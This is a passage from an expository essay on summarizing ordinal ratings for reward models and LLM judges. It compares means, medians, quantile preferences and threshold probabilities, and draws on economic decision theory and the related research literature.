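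Published findings are less sensitive to respacing than this invented example. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some respacing of the categories could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but a typical departure from equal spacing could reverse only about 25%. Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions rest on, almost none that were significant at the 5% level could be reversed by a departure of that size. Respacing is therefore fairly unlikely to reverse a clear difference in means, but it could well reverse a narrow lead between two policies with very different distributions.

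The sizes of effects are much less secure than their signs. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, it would take about $226,000 a year to offset the loss of wellbeing from unemployment if the steps between categories are equal. With spacings that have a cost of up to 0.20, the figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. Sizes also matter in training a language model, because of the KL penalty.

### Comparing medians instead

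*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem with median regression, which estimates how a group's median depends on income, age and other variables. In the example with means of 1 and 0.8, the first group also has the higher median, and its median remains higher for every positive c because respacing preserves the order of medians.

When two groups have the same median category, we can't tell from the answers which group has the higher underlying median. A standard model can rank them if happiness is normally distributed in both groups, because the median then equals the mean, but this again requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

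People may also draw the boundaries between categories in different places. When the survey had at least four categories, Bond and Lang could test whether groups used the same boundaries, assuming a normal distribution or a log-normal transformation of one. They rejected the hypothesis of shared boundaries in every case. If one group of judges says "good" where another says "fair", this affects medians and threshold probabilities as well as means, because ordinal invariance protects only against a relabelling that all judges share.

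### Learning the cutpoints

Ordinal regression estimates the widths of the categories instead of assuming that they are equal. The model gives each item a hidden score s on a continuous line. A rater perceives s plus some random noise and reports the category in which the perceived value falls. The boundaries between categories are called cutpoints. If ζ(k) is the cutpoint just above category k and F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, the probability of a rating of k or lower is

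F(ζ(k) − s)

Training estimates the scores and the cutpoints together.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reward models, using comparisons in which people say how much better one response is than another, for example slightly or significantly. The hidden quantity is the difference between the two responses' rewards. Earlier methods assigned numbers to these grades by hand. The developers of Llama 2, for instance, tried required margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Learning the cutpoints avoids having to choose these numbers. The resulting models' predictions were within one grade of the human rating in about 85% of new comparisons, and their accuracy on standard benchmarks was competitive with or better than that of the older methods.

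The learned distances still depend on an assumption about the noise. If A's ratings all belong to a single response, "good" is 1.6 times as wide as "fair" on the hidden line with logistic noise and 1.7 times as wide with normal noise. With Gumbel noise, which is skewed, the ratio is 2.6 if the long tail points upwards and 1.1 if it points downwards. The model reproduces A's ratings exactly under all four assumptions.

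Ratings of many responses narrow the possibilities only if the noise has the same shape and size for every response. That assumption gives the hidden line a unit, because a given distance then always represents the same amount of noise. It also prevents the rating distributions of two responses from crossing, since the response with the higher s is more likely to reach every category. Such a model therefore could not fit both a response with A's ratings and one with B's. Allowing the size of the noise to vary would permit crossing, but the ranking of means would then depend on the scale again, as Bond and Lang showed.

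Afsharrad and colleagues also offer a training loss that does not model probabilities. It adds a penalty for each cutpoint that the reward difference falls on the wrong side of, so the shape of the penalty replaces the shape of the noise. They prove that either loss can have unbounded solutions unless training also penalizes large values. If a model already orders every training example correctly, enlarging all its scores and cutpoints together keeps lowering the loss. The strength of the penalty on large values therefore helps determine the size of the unit.

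Ordinary reward models make a similar assumption. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, this amounts to giving each response's quality a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The difference between two scores is then the log-odds that a person will prefer the first response. It measures how reliably people prefer that response, not how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone may prefer the version of a letter without a spelling mistake, even though the mistake does little harm.

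The model in that paper is trained to maximize the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. This objective uses only the order of the nine possible ratings, so the comparisons give no reason to think that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the ratings into a score afterwards assumes that the steps are equal.

### Whether distances help to predict preferences

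If the distances between categories carry useful information, summaries that use them should predict people's preferences better than summaries that use only the order of the categories. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each score. They summarized these probabilities in several ways and checked how often each summary put the preferred response in a pair ahead, counting a tie as half a point.

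The table shows how accurately GPT-4o rates responses without written reasoning on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses. It also includes the results of repeating the test with scores from 1 to 99.

| Summary | Uses distances? | Accuracy, 9 scores | Accuracy, 99 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Risk-averse mean | yes | 88.4% | 86.7% |
| Mean rounded to a whole score | yes | 85.2% | 86.5% |
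| Median | no | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| 1st percentile | no | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| Comparison at all quantiles | no | 87.9% | 86.6% |
| Win rate | no | 87.8% | 86.6% |

The risk-averse mean subtracts a measure of downward spread from the mean. The comparison at all quantiles favours the response that scores higher at the larger share of quantile levels.

The mean beat the median by 3.4 points on the nine-score scale, but ties explain this gap, so it need not mean that the distances carry information. The median produced ties on 17% of the pairs, and a tie is scored like a coin flip, at 50%. The mean was right on 70% of those pairs, a 20-point advantage that adds about 3.4 points over all pairs. On the remaining pairs the two were equally accurate.

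The rounded mean's performance also suggests that registering small differences matters more than using the distances between categories. It uses those distances, like the mean, but it tied on 16% of pairs and scored only 85.2%. The comparison at all quantiles and the win rate ignore distances, yet they came within 0.2 points of the mean because they can register small differences. With 99 scores, the median's ties fell to 9% and its gap to the mean narrowed to 1.5 points, partly because the mean became less accurate.

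Ties therefore explain nearly all of the median's deficit, and the distances seem to have added almost nothing. This does not prove the distances meaningless, because the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a response averaged less than one point on the nine-score scale. Distributions this narrow probably seldom cross in ways that matter, so most pairs would have the same order under any reasonable spacing. Human ratings that split like B's would be a harder test of whether the spacing matters.

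The experiment also measures only agreement with existing labels on fixed pairs of responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not train a policy on any of these summaries, so the risk-averse mean's 0.4-point lead is no evidence that it would resist a policy that learns to inflate its ratings.

### How the choice of scale changes the ratings

A finer scale reduces ties, which can make a judge more consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's scores for individual responses with its choices between pairs. With whole scores from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B's scores contradicted its choices on 23.3% of pairs. Using a finer scale and averaging the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, reduced this to 14.9%. Equal scores counted as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison had a winner, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

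Language models do not use fine scales evenly. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o reason before scoring from 1 to 99, it gave a typical multiple of five a probability of 0.036 and a typical neighbouring number only 0.002. A 99-point scale may therefore behave more like one with about twenty categories.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate about 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted all scores to the range 1 to 7 and compared them with average human ratings. The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, were slightly more accurate, with an average error per sentence of 0.44 points against 0.55 for the other two. Most models came close to the human average on any scale, but changing only the scale sometimes shifted a model's average deviation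 from the human ratings by up to 0.93 points.

Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, even though that scale has seven equally spaced categories, just like the scale from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between the least and the most toxic. A harmless sentence would then receive a 0 when it belongs near −3. Ordinal invariance does not prevent this error, because the new labels change which category the judge chooses, and that can change a median or a threshold probability as easily as a mean.

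## Quantile preferences as a theory of rational choice

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a person assigns a number to each outcome and maximizes the average. This is of little use to someone who doubts that the distances between outcomes mean anything, so economists have asked whether a person who maximizes a median or a lower quantile could also count as rational.

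Whether maximizing a quantile is rational depends on what one requires of a rational choice. Manski noted in 1986 that some theorists find the axioms behind expected utility so compelling that they regard any departure as a mistake, which people would correct once they noticed it. He took a more permissive view, under which any consistent ordering of probability distributions is rational, and did not claim that quantiles were superior. He also gave no axioms from which quantile maximization would follow, but Rostek did so in 2010.

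### Rostek's axioms

Rostek uses Leonard Savage's 1954 framework. It begins with possible states of the world and with acts, which assign an outcome to every state. An event is a set of states. Choosing a policy is an act. The state determines which prompt arrives, what the policy answers and who judges the answer, and the outcome is the rating. The framework does not supply probabilities. An observer sees only which acts a person prefers and must infer the person's beliefs and values from those preferences.

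Five axioms identify the people who maximize a quantile:

- **Ordering.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Pivotal monotonicity.** Every act has a pivotal event, on which it gives a single outcome x. The outcomes elsewhere can change freely, provided that those better than x remain at least as good as x and those worse than x remain no better. Only a change to x itself can make the act better or worse.
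- **Comparative probability.** Suppose the person would rather have a good outcome on event E and a bad one on event F than the other way round. Changing what happens outside E and F must not reverse this preference.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- **Event continuity.** It is possible to divide the states into pieces so small that adding any one of them to an event does not overturn a strict preference.

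Pivotal monotonicity is the central axiom. For a person who maximizes the median, the pivotal event under policy A is that A gets a 4, its median rating. Turning the 4s into 5s matters to this person, but turning all the 2s and 3s into 1s or the 5s into 4s does not. Rostek describes the pivotal outcome as the one the person considers typical. For someone who maximizes the 10% quantile, A's typical outcome is a 2.

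Rostek proves that a person satisfies the five axioms if and only if they always prefer the act with the higher τ-quantile of utility, for a unique τ, some set of beliefs and some utility function. If τ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the beliefs are a unique probability distribution. The utility function is ordinal, so any assignment of numbers that puts the outcomes in the right order represents the preferences equally well. Under expected utility, a person's choices also determine the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes.

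Recovering the beliefs was the hard part of the proof. Savage offers a person a choice between a prize if E happens and the same prize if F happens, and concludes that the person thinks the chosen event more likely. This fails for someone who maximizes the median and gives E a probability of .30 and F a probability of .20. Both bets usually lose, so the person is indifferent between them. Rostek adds a third event, with a probability of .25 for example, to both bets. One bet now wins with probability .55 and the other with .45, so the person strictly prefers the first. Comparative probability guarantees that the recovered beliefs add up as probabilities should. Without it, the person would still maximize a quantile, but the probability of "E or F" might differ from the sum of the probabilities of E and F even when the two cannot both happen.

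Event continuity awkwardly requires infinitely many states. De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, give another set of axioms that works with finitely many. Their main axiom is that any increasing relabelling of the outcomes leaves the preference between two acts unchanged. Someone who already accepts ordinal invariance may find this easier to accept than a pivotal event, but it assumes more directly what the theory is meant to justify.

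### Maximin and maximax

With τ = 0, a person chooses the act whose worst possible outcome is best, which is the maximin rule. With τ = 1, the person compares only the best possible outcomes, which is the maximax rule. The lowest ratings that A, B and C can receive are 2, 1 and 3, so maximin picks C. Their highest ratings are 5, 5 and 4, so maximax leaves A and B tied, although B gets a 5 more than five times as often as A does.

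Neither rule uses probabilities, except to determine which outcomes are possible, so the theorem cannot recover unique beliefs at the extremes. If C had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a 1, maximin would rank it level with B. Rostek repeats the common complaint that people who followed maximin would never invest or drive a car. An older compromise, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, but it still ignores how likely they are and depends on the distances between outcomes. Intermediate quantiles avoid both problems.

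### How τ measures attitude to risk

In expected utility theory, a person is averse to risk if each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. This is a statement about distances, so it has no meaning for someone whose utility is only ordinal. Manski found a definition of risk that uses only the order of outcomes: one option is riskier than another if the safer option's cumulative distribution starts out lower, crosses the other once and is higher from then on. B is riskier than C in this sense:

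| Probability of this rating or lower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | .20 | .25 | .30 | .45 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | .55 | 1 | 1 |

C is less likely than B to receive a very low rating, and also less likely to receive a very high one. Which of them a person chooses depends on τ:

| τ | B's quantile | C's quantile | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to .20 | 1 | 3 | C |
| above .20, up to .25 | 2 | 3 | C |
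| above .25, up to .30 | 3 | 3 | either |
| above .30, up to .45 | 4 | 3 | B |
| above .45, up to .55 | 5 | 3 | B |
| above .55 | 5 | 4 | B |

Manski proved that this pattern holds whenever two distributions cross once. As τ rises, the choice switches at most once, from the safer option to the riskier one, possibly with a stretch of indifference in between. A lower τ therefore always means at least as much caution. By this single-crossing criterion, B is riskier than A, and A is riskier than C.

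The usual definition of risk in expected utility theory requires the two options to have the same mean, so it cannot compare B and C, whose means differ. Single crossing does not use means, and respacing the categories cannot affect it. It also allows a complete ranking of people by caution, whereas under expected utility one person may be more cautious than another about small sums and less cautious about large ones. However, single crossing cannot rank two options whose distributions cross more than once. It also provides no natural point of neutrality, and Manski sees no compelling theoretical reason to choose the median, an obvious candidate.

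Statistics gives τ another interpretation. Suppose someone must predict a rating and is penalized in proportion to the size of the error, at a higher rate for predicting too high than for predicting too low. The best prediction is then a quantile, and it is the 10% quantile if overpredictions are penalized nine times as heavily as underpredictions. A person with τ = 0.1 therefore judges each option by the forecast of someone who minds a disappointment nine times as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size.

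### Whether people choose by quantiles

*Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants made 242 choices between pairs of money lotteries. In one kind of task, lottery A paid 6 or 10 and lottery B paid 2 or 16. If the lower payment has a probability of .3 in A and .1 in B, people with τ up to .1 compare 6 with 2 and choose A, while everyone with a higher τ chooses B. A series of such choices with different probabilities narrows down a person's τ. The paper fitted both a quantile model and an expected utility model to each participant's choices.

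The quantile model fitted better for 30% to 50% of participants, depending on the criterion. The published version of *Do people maximize quantiles?* reports 32% to 55%. The average estimate of τ was 0.42, and about 80% of participants had estimates between 0.3 and 0.6. So very few people behaved as if they were maximizing a 5% or 10% quantile. When the stakes rose modestly, people looked more risk-averse under the expected utility model, but the estimates of τ did not change.

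In another part of the experiment, participants chose a decision rule for a computer program to apply on their behalf. Three of the six rules maximized expected utility and three maximized a quantile. Again, 30% to 50% of participants counted as quantile maximizers. People choosing at random would have picked a quantile rule half the time, which weakens this evidence. The experiment also compared quantile maximization only with expected utility, not with theories that describe actual choices better, such as prospect theory.

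De Castro, Galvao and Nunes (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, cite a later experiment in which people chose investment portfolios. When participants could clearly see how the payoff distributions differed, they chose more like quantile maximizers than like people trading off mean against variance. The reverse was true when the differences were hard to see.

### What happens away from the quantile

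A person who maximizes a quantile can be indifferent to a clear improvement. Suppose a developer fixes B so that all its 1s become 3s. The new version does better a fifth of the time and never does worse, but both versions have a median of 5. A person who maximizes the mean would always prefer such an improvement, because raising any rating raises the mean.

Manski accepts that the theory, taken at face value, makes people indifferent between too many options, so he proposes breaking ties with a list of further quantiles. In the example, the 10% quantile breaks the tie because it is 1 for the old version of B and 3 for the new one. With a long enough list, an improved option always wins. If two cumulative distributions differ at some category, their quantiles differ for every τ between the two values, and a list that runs through all the fractions between 0 and 1 eventually includes such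 a τ. No earlier quantile on the list can be higher for the dominated option, so the dominant one is chosen.

The refinement uses later quantiles only to break ties in earlier ones. If the median comes first, the 10% quantile has no influence unless the medians are equal. Ties are common on a five-category scale, so later quantiles will often determine the choice there, but the refinement changes little with finely graded scores, where ties are rare.

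A more serious objection is that a quantile does not depend on the size of the losses below it. Consider two loans, each with an independent 4% chance of total default. Putting 100 into one loan gives a 5% quantile of 100, because the chance of default is below 5%. Putting 50 into each gives a 5% quantile of 50, because the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%. A person with τ = 0.05 would therefore put everything into one loan, despite a 4% chance of losing it all. Value at risk has the same defect, and financial theorists have criticized it on these grounds since the 1990s.

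Rostek replies that this criticism rests on the standards of people who care about averages. A quantile maximizer cares how likely a bad outcome is, not how bad it is. But she accepts that nobody should use the rule when the spread of outcomes matters. Her health insurance example shows how unusual the resulting behaviour can be. If insurers offer full cover at a fair price, expected utility theory predicts that every risk-averse person will buy it. In the quantile model, only people with τ = 0 insure fully, and some buy no insurance at all, because each person insures only against the losses they consider typical.

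A median maximizer doesn't mind if all of A's 2s and 3s become 1s. One could reply that rating categories have an order but no distances, so the size of the loss is undefined, but this is only a partial defense because a 1 is worse than a 3 under every spacing. A lower τ shrinks the part of the distribution that is ignored at the bottom but doesn't remove it. Someone who maximizes the 10% quantile is indifferent to how bad the ratings below it are, and these can make up almost a tenth of the total.

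### The sure-thing principle

Rostek keeps Savage's numbering for her axioms but leaves out P2, the sure-thing principle. The usual illustration of this principle is that a person who would choose the same act after learning that an event will happen as after learning that it will not should choose that act before finding out.

Quantiles violate this principle. Suppose one of two prompts will arrive, each with probability one half, and a developer who maximizes the median must choose between policies P and Q:

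| | Ratings on the first prompt | Ratings on the second prompt | Median on each prompt | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 (51%) or 1 (49%) | 2 (51%) or 1 (49%) | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| Q | 3 (always) | 1 (51%) or 5 (49%) | 3 and 1 | 3 |

P has the higher median on each prompt, but Q has the higher median when the two prompts are pooled. P's pooled ratings are 49% 1s, 25.5% 2s and 25.5% 4s, and Q's are 25.5% 1s, 50% 3s and 24.5% 5s. The separate medians don't reflect that P nearly had a median of 1 on both prompts, or that Q nearly had a median of 5 on the second, but the pooled medians are affected by this.

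The mean cannot produce such a conflict, because the mean over both prompts is the average of the means on each. Here Q has the higher mean on the first prompt, by 3 to 2.53, and on the second, by 2.96 to 1.51, so it also has the higher mean over both.

Under Savage's formal version of the principle, if two acts have the same outcomes on an event, those outcomes should not affect the choice between the acts. The example violates this too. If we keep the ratings on the first prompt and give both policies the same ratings on the second, the order of the pooled medians depends on those shared ratings. When the shared ratings are 98% 5s and 2% 1s, the pooled medians are 4 for P and 3 for Q. When they are 60% 1s and 40% 5s, the pooled medians are 1 for P and 3 for Q.

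A person with such preferences will not keep to a plan. The developer chooses Q before the prompt arrives, then wants to switch to P whatever the prompt is. Somebody could exploit this by charging a small fee to exchange P for Q beforehand and another to change back afterwards. De Castro and Galvao prove more generally that when people apply a quantile to the whole distribution at each date, their preferences today can be the reverse of their preferences tomorrow in every possible state.

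### A version that is consistent over time

De Castro and Galvao remedy this by working backwards. A person first finds each plan's quantile after each possible next piece of information, and then takes the quantile of those values, rather than taking one quantile of the pooled distribution. In the example, P's medians on the two prompts are 4 and 2, and their median is 2 (the lower value, since each has probability one half). Q's medians are 3 and 1, and their median is 1. The developer now prefers P both before and after the prompt arrives.

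For a longer sequence of decisions, the value of a plan at time t is

V(t) = u(t) + δ · Q_τ[V(t + 1)]

where u(t) is the utility received at that time, δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the quantile is conditional on what the person knows at time t. Expected utility has the same formula with a mean in place of the quantile. Consistency follows from the fact that quantiles respect dominance. If two plans are the same today and one will have at least as high a value tomorrow in every state, then the quantile of tomorrow's value is also at least as high, and so is its value today.

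De Castro and Galvao show that the standard methods for solving long decision problems step by step still work under quantile preferences. De Castro and colleagues extended these methods in 2025 to problems with a finite set of choices, such as whether to accept a job offer. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) is part of a recent effort to estimate τ from economic data. Most earlier work fixed τ in advance and estimated the other parameters.

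The drawback of this consistency is that the pooled distribution no longer determines the value of a policy. Suppose a policy receives 60% 5s and 40% 1s overall. If it has this split on every prompt, the median of its medians is 5. But if it gets a 5 40% of the time on three fifths of prompts and 90% of the time on the rest, the pooled ratings are unchanged, while the median is 1 on most prompts and so the median of the medians is 1. Similarly, a party can win most of the votes in an election by districts and still lose most of the seats.

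The result therefore depends on the order in which people learn things. In economic problems, time often fixes that order. With ratings, an analyst could take the median over judges for each prompt and then over prompts, or the median over prompts for each judge and then over judges. The two procedures may rank policies differently, and the theory does not determine which is right.

Another drawback appears when utility accumulates over time. A sum of utilities, like an average of medians, depends on the distances between categories, even when nothing is uncertain. De Castro and Galvao acknowledge this "cardinal" flavour and argue that it follows from a reasonable axiom, which requires a plan that is better in every state to be better overall. The cardinality also has an advantage for economists. The shape of the utility function describes only how willing people are to shift consumption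 from one date to another, while τ alone describes their attitude to risk. Expected utility uses the same curve for both. The drawback disappears if there is only one rating, at the end, because respacing the categories then leaves the median of medians unchanged. This is consistent with Chambers's theorem, which covers only summaries of a single pooled distribution.

### When the distribution runs over people

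So far τ has described one person's attitude to risk. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a planner who chooses a policy for a whole population. The distribution then shows how well off different people are, and a lower τ expresses a stronger aversion to inequality. At the lower limit of τ, the planner judges a policy by how well off the worst-off person is, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed. Medical researchers already use a quantile rule when they compare treatments by median survival time.

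Manski and Mullahy's main application is to health economics, where analysts usually average people's valuations of different states of health. The scale they use, the quality-adjusted life year, requires a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 to be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. Ranking by a quantile doesn't require this, but it does require that different people's levels of welfare be comparable, just as a quantile over judges requires that the judges mean the same thing by "good".

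The objection about losses below the quantile is more pressing here, because the losses now fall on particular people. Social choice theorists call the rule positional dictatorship, since the welfare of the person at one rank in the distribution determines how outcomes are ranked. With τ = 0.1, a planner would not object if conditions became much worse for everybody in the worst-off twentieth. With τ = 0, the planner would object to losses for the worst-off person, but would give no weight to anybody else's welfare.

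The rule also does not depend on which user gives which rating. Suppose five users rate one policy 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the same users, in the same order, rate another 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two policies have the same distribution of ratings, and therefore the same quantiles, although four of the five users prefer the first. Manski and Mullahy say explicitly that they compare the quantiles of two distributions, not the quantiles of individual gains and losses.

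Uncertain ratings often mix risk with disagreement, and a pooled quantile treats them alike. Policy B's 1s could come from either. A low τ expresses caution if every user has a one-in-five chance of a bad answer each time, but concern for a minority if the same fifth of users always get bad answers. A developer might reasonably be more tolerant of the first case than the second, and could then take the median over each user's answers and the 10% quantile of those medians over users. B would score 5 in the first case, because every user's median is 5, and 1 in the second. Manski and Mullahy leave combining individual uncertainty with differences between people to future work.

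### When people disagree about τ

People may also disagree about which quantile to maximize. Suppose one member of a committee wants to maximize the 10% quantile and another the median. If they compromise on the 30% quantile, they may select an option that both consider worse. For example, let option X be rated 2 with probability .4 and 5 otherwise, and let option Y be rated 1 with probability .2 and 4 otherwise. Both members prefer X, but Y has the higher 30% quantile.

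| | 10% quantile | 30% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Both members prefer X, but the compromise selects Y.

Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, studies rules that take a weighted average of an option's quantiles, including rules that put all the weight on one quantile. The paper proves that if such a rule never goes against a unanimous preference, it gives no weight to any quantile level that nobody in the group holds. A rule that uses a single quantile must therefore use a level that some member holds, which makes that member's view decisive. If a weighted-average rule must also favour an option whenever some members prefer it and nobody objects, it must give some weight to every level that somebody holds.

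Nguyen instead proposes averaging the quantiles that the members care about. With equal weights, X scores 3.5 and Y scores 2.5, in line with the unanimous preference. But the ranking then depends on the spacing of the categories again. A has a 10% quantile of 2 and a median of 4, B has 1 and 5, and C has 3 and 3, so all three policies score 3. Raising the value of category 5 puts B first, and lowering the value of category 1 puts B last. The mean is the rule in this family that weights every quantile level equally.

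A group that wants to keep ordinal invariance can accept a weaker form of unanimity. Nguyen shows that any single τ between the lowest and highest in the group preserves the members' agreement about whether an option is at least as good as a given certain rating. The committee could therefore use the 30% quantile. It would never choose a guaranteed 3 over an option that both members thought better, though it might still choose Y over X.

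## Maximizing the probability of an acceptable rating

Threshold probabilities have the same ordinal invariance as quantiles. They are also averages, so they avoid the conflict between separate and pooled prompts. But somebody has to choose the threshold.

### From insurance to ordinal utility

The rule comes from insurance. In 1926 the actuary Filip Lundberg studied the probability of ruin, the chance that claims will exhaust a company's funds. Harald Cramér turned this work into a coherent theory, partly in a 1930 monograph, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*. Manski traces the threshold rule to this monograph, relying on a 1950 report by the economist Jacob Marschak. In 1952 Roy proposed a similar rule for investors, choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster. *Comment: "Safety First–An Expected Utility Principle"* (2009)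 contrasts the aim of Roy's rule, economic survival, with Markowitz's aim of maximizing expected utility.

Maximizing the probability of an acceptable rating is a special case of maximizing expected utility, with utility 1 for acceptable ratings and 0 for the rest. Manski reports that Arrow (1951) noted this in his survey *Alternative Approaches to the Theory of Choice in Risk-Taking Situations*. Manski suspects that the remark discouraged further study because a utility function with only two values looked uninteresting.

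Manski pointed out that any two numbers could replace 0 and 1, provided that acceptable ratings get the higher one. The only choice left about how to space the ratings is where to split the scale into acceptable and unacceptable.

### The link with quantiles

A policy's τ-quantile is at least k exactly when F(k − 1), its probability of a rating below k, is less than τ. This is equivalent to S(k) = 1 − F(k − 1), its probability of a rating of k or higher, exceeding 1 − τ, or .90 when τ = 0.1. A always reaches 2 but reaches 3 with a probability of only .88, so its 10% quantile is 2. C always reaches 3 but reaches 4 with a probability of only .45, so its 10% quantile is 3. The threshold rule that maximizes the probability of a rating of at least 3 also ranks C first, by 1 to .88. If A's probability of at least 3 rose to .91, the two policies would tie on the 10% quantile, but the threshold rule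 would still rank C first.

A quantile rule fixes the confidence, whereas a threshold rule fixes the category, but we can still maximize a quantile by maximizing threshold probabilities. For the 10% quantile, we work down from the top of the scale, finding the highest probability that any policy has of reaching at least each category, until that probability exceeds .90. B has the highest probability of a 5, at .55, and of at least a 4, at .70. C reaches at least a 3 with probability 1, so the best attainable 10% quantile is 3, and C attains it.

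The two rules behave differently when someone draws several responses and keeps the best, a case close to Manski's example of a person who pays to sample several offers at once. If a single response is acceptable with probability p and the draws are independent, at least one of n responses is acceptable with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that the best of several independent draws is acceptable rises with p, the probability that a single draw is acceptable, so the policy with the highest p ranks first for any number of draws. A ranking by quantile can change with the number of draws. If a single draw falls at or below a category with probability F, the best of two does so with probability F², so the 10% quantile of the best of two is about the 32% quantile of a single draw (√.10 ≈ .32). That quantile is 4 for B and 3 for the other policies, so B moves from last place with one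 draw to first with two.

### Pooling prompts

Suppose a fraction w of prompts are of one kind and the rest of another, and a policy's responses are acceptable with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the two kinds. Its overall threshold probability is the weighted average

w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂

A policy that does better on both kinds of prompt must therefore do better overall, and the reversal that medians produced for policies P and Q cannot happen. Savage's formal version of the sure-thing principle also holds. If two policies have the same ratings on one kind of prompt, those ratings add the same amount to both totals and cannot affect the choice. (Manski remarks in passing that threshold probabilities, like quantiles, do not iterate, but the formula shows that they do.)

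For the same reason, averaging over judges first or prompts first gives the same result as long as the weights stay the same, which was not true of the median of medians. The corresponding disadvantage is that a threshold probability, like a mean, does not show whether the failures are concentrated on a few users.

### Choosing the threshold

| Acceptable rating | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
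| At least 2 | 1 | .80 | 1 | A or C |
| At least 3 | .88 | .75 | 1 | C |
| At least 4 | .60 | .70 | .45 | B |
| 5 only | .10 | .55 | 0 | B |

Moving the threshold by one category, from "fair" to "good", takes B from last place to first and C from first to last. Manski proved that if two distributions cross once, a low threshold favours the safer one and a high threshold favours the riskier one. A high threshold therefore encourages risk-taking, because a policy that reliably earns 3s gets no credit for its reliability when the threshold is 4.

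The designer can influence the result by choosing the threshold, much as they can with a mean by choosing the number assigned to each category, but there are far fewer options. A five-category scale has only four possible thresholds, so it is practical to report all four. If one policy leads at every threshold, it dominates the others and there is no need to choose a threshold.

Otherwise the best defence of a threshold is that the category has a meaning apart from its place on the scale. Ruin has such a meaning, because a company without funds cannot pay its claims. "Good" has one only if the instructions to judges define it, for example as an answer that a user could rely on without correcting it. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, observe that government contractors often have exact specifications to meet, while commercial firms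 have to guess what their customers require. Most developers of language models probably have to guess too.

### When the threshold is uncertain

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, consider a person who wants to reach a threshold T but is unsure where it lies. If T is independent of the outcome, the value of an outcome x is the probability that x is good enough:

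U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

Averaging U over an option's possible outcomes gives the probability that the option meets the threshold. Conversely, Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that any bounded, increasing utility function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and read as the distribution of an uncertain threshold. Bordley and LiCalzi extend the result to Savage's axioms, so an observer could not tell from someone's choices whether they were maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain threshold.

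The distance between two categories can then be read as the probability that the higher one is good enough and the lower one is not. The ordinary mean on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to a threshold that is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5. A reaches these thresholds with probabilities 1, .88, .60 and .10, which average .645, so its mean is 1 + 4 × .645 = 3.58. A win rate is also the probability of reaching a threshold, in this case the reference policy's rating, except that a tie counts as half a success.

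A developer who doubts that the categories are equally spaced could therefore ask users for the lowest rating they would accept and use the answers to set the spacing. If half say "fair" and half say "good", the probability of satisfying a randomly chosen user is .74 for A and .725 for both B and C. A ranks first, although it does not beat both B and C at any single threshold.

Bordley and LiCalzi think groups may find it easier to discuss thresholds than utilities. In their example, three executives put the minimum acceptable profit at 8–12%, 9–11% and 10–14%, and can then ask each other for reasons. They may still disagree, and when members have separate standards, the group must also decide how many of them to satisfy. For example, if two users each independently accept "fair" with probability .5, a "fair" rating satisfies both with probability .25 and at least one with probability .75.

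| Aim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy both users | .67 | .71 | .59 |
| Satisfy a user chosen at random | .74 | .725 | .725 |
| Satisfy at least one user | .81 | .74 | .86 |

Each aim selects a different policy.

The equivalence with expected utility also requires the threshold to be independent of the option. Bordley and LiCalzi note that people often raise their expectations when they have access to something promising. If users demand more of a policy that is usually excellent, the same rating may be acceptable from A and disappointing from B. No fixed set of values for the five categories can represent this.

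### When some failures are worse than others

A single threshold treats all ratings below it alike. Suppose 28 of every 100 ratings of A are 3s, and a change to A turns 2 of them into 4s and the other 26 into 1s. The probability of a rating of at least 4 rises from .60 to .62, so the change counts as an improvement under a threshold at "good", even though more than a quarter of the ratings fall from fair to bad.

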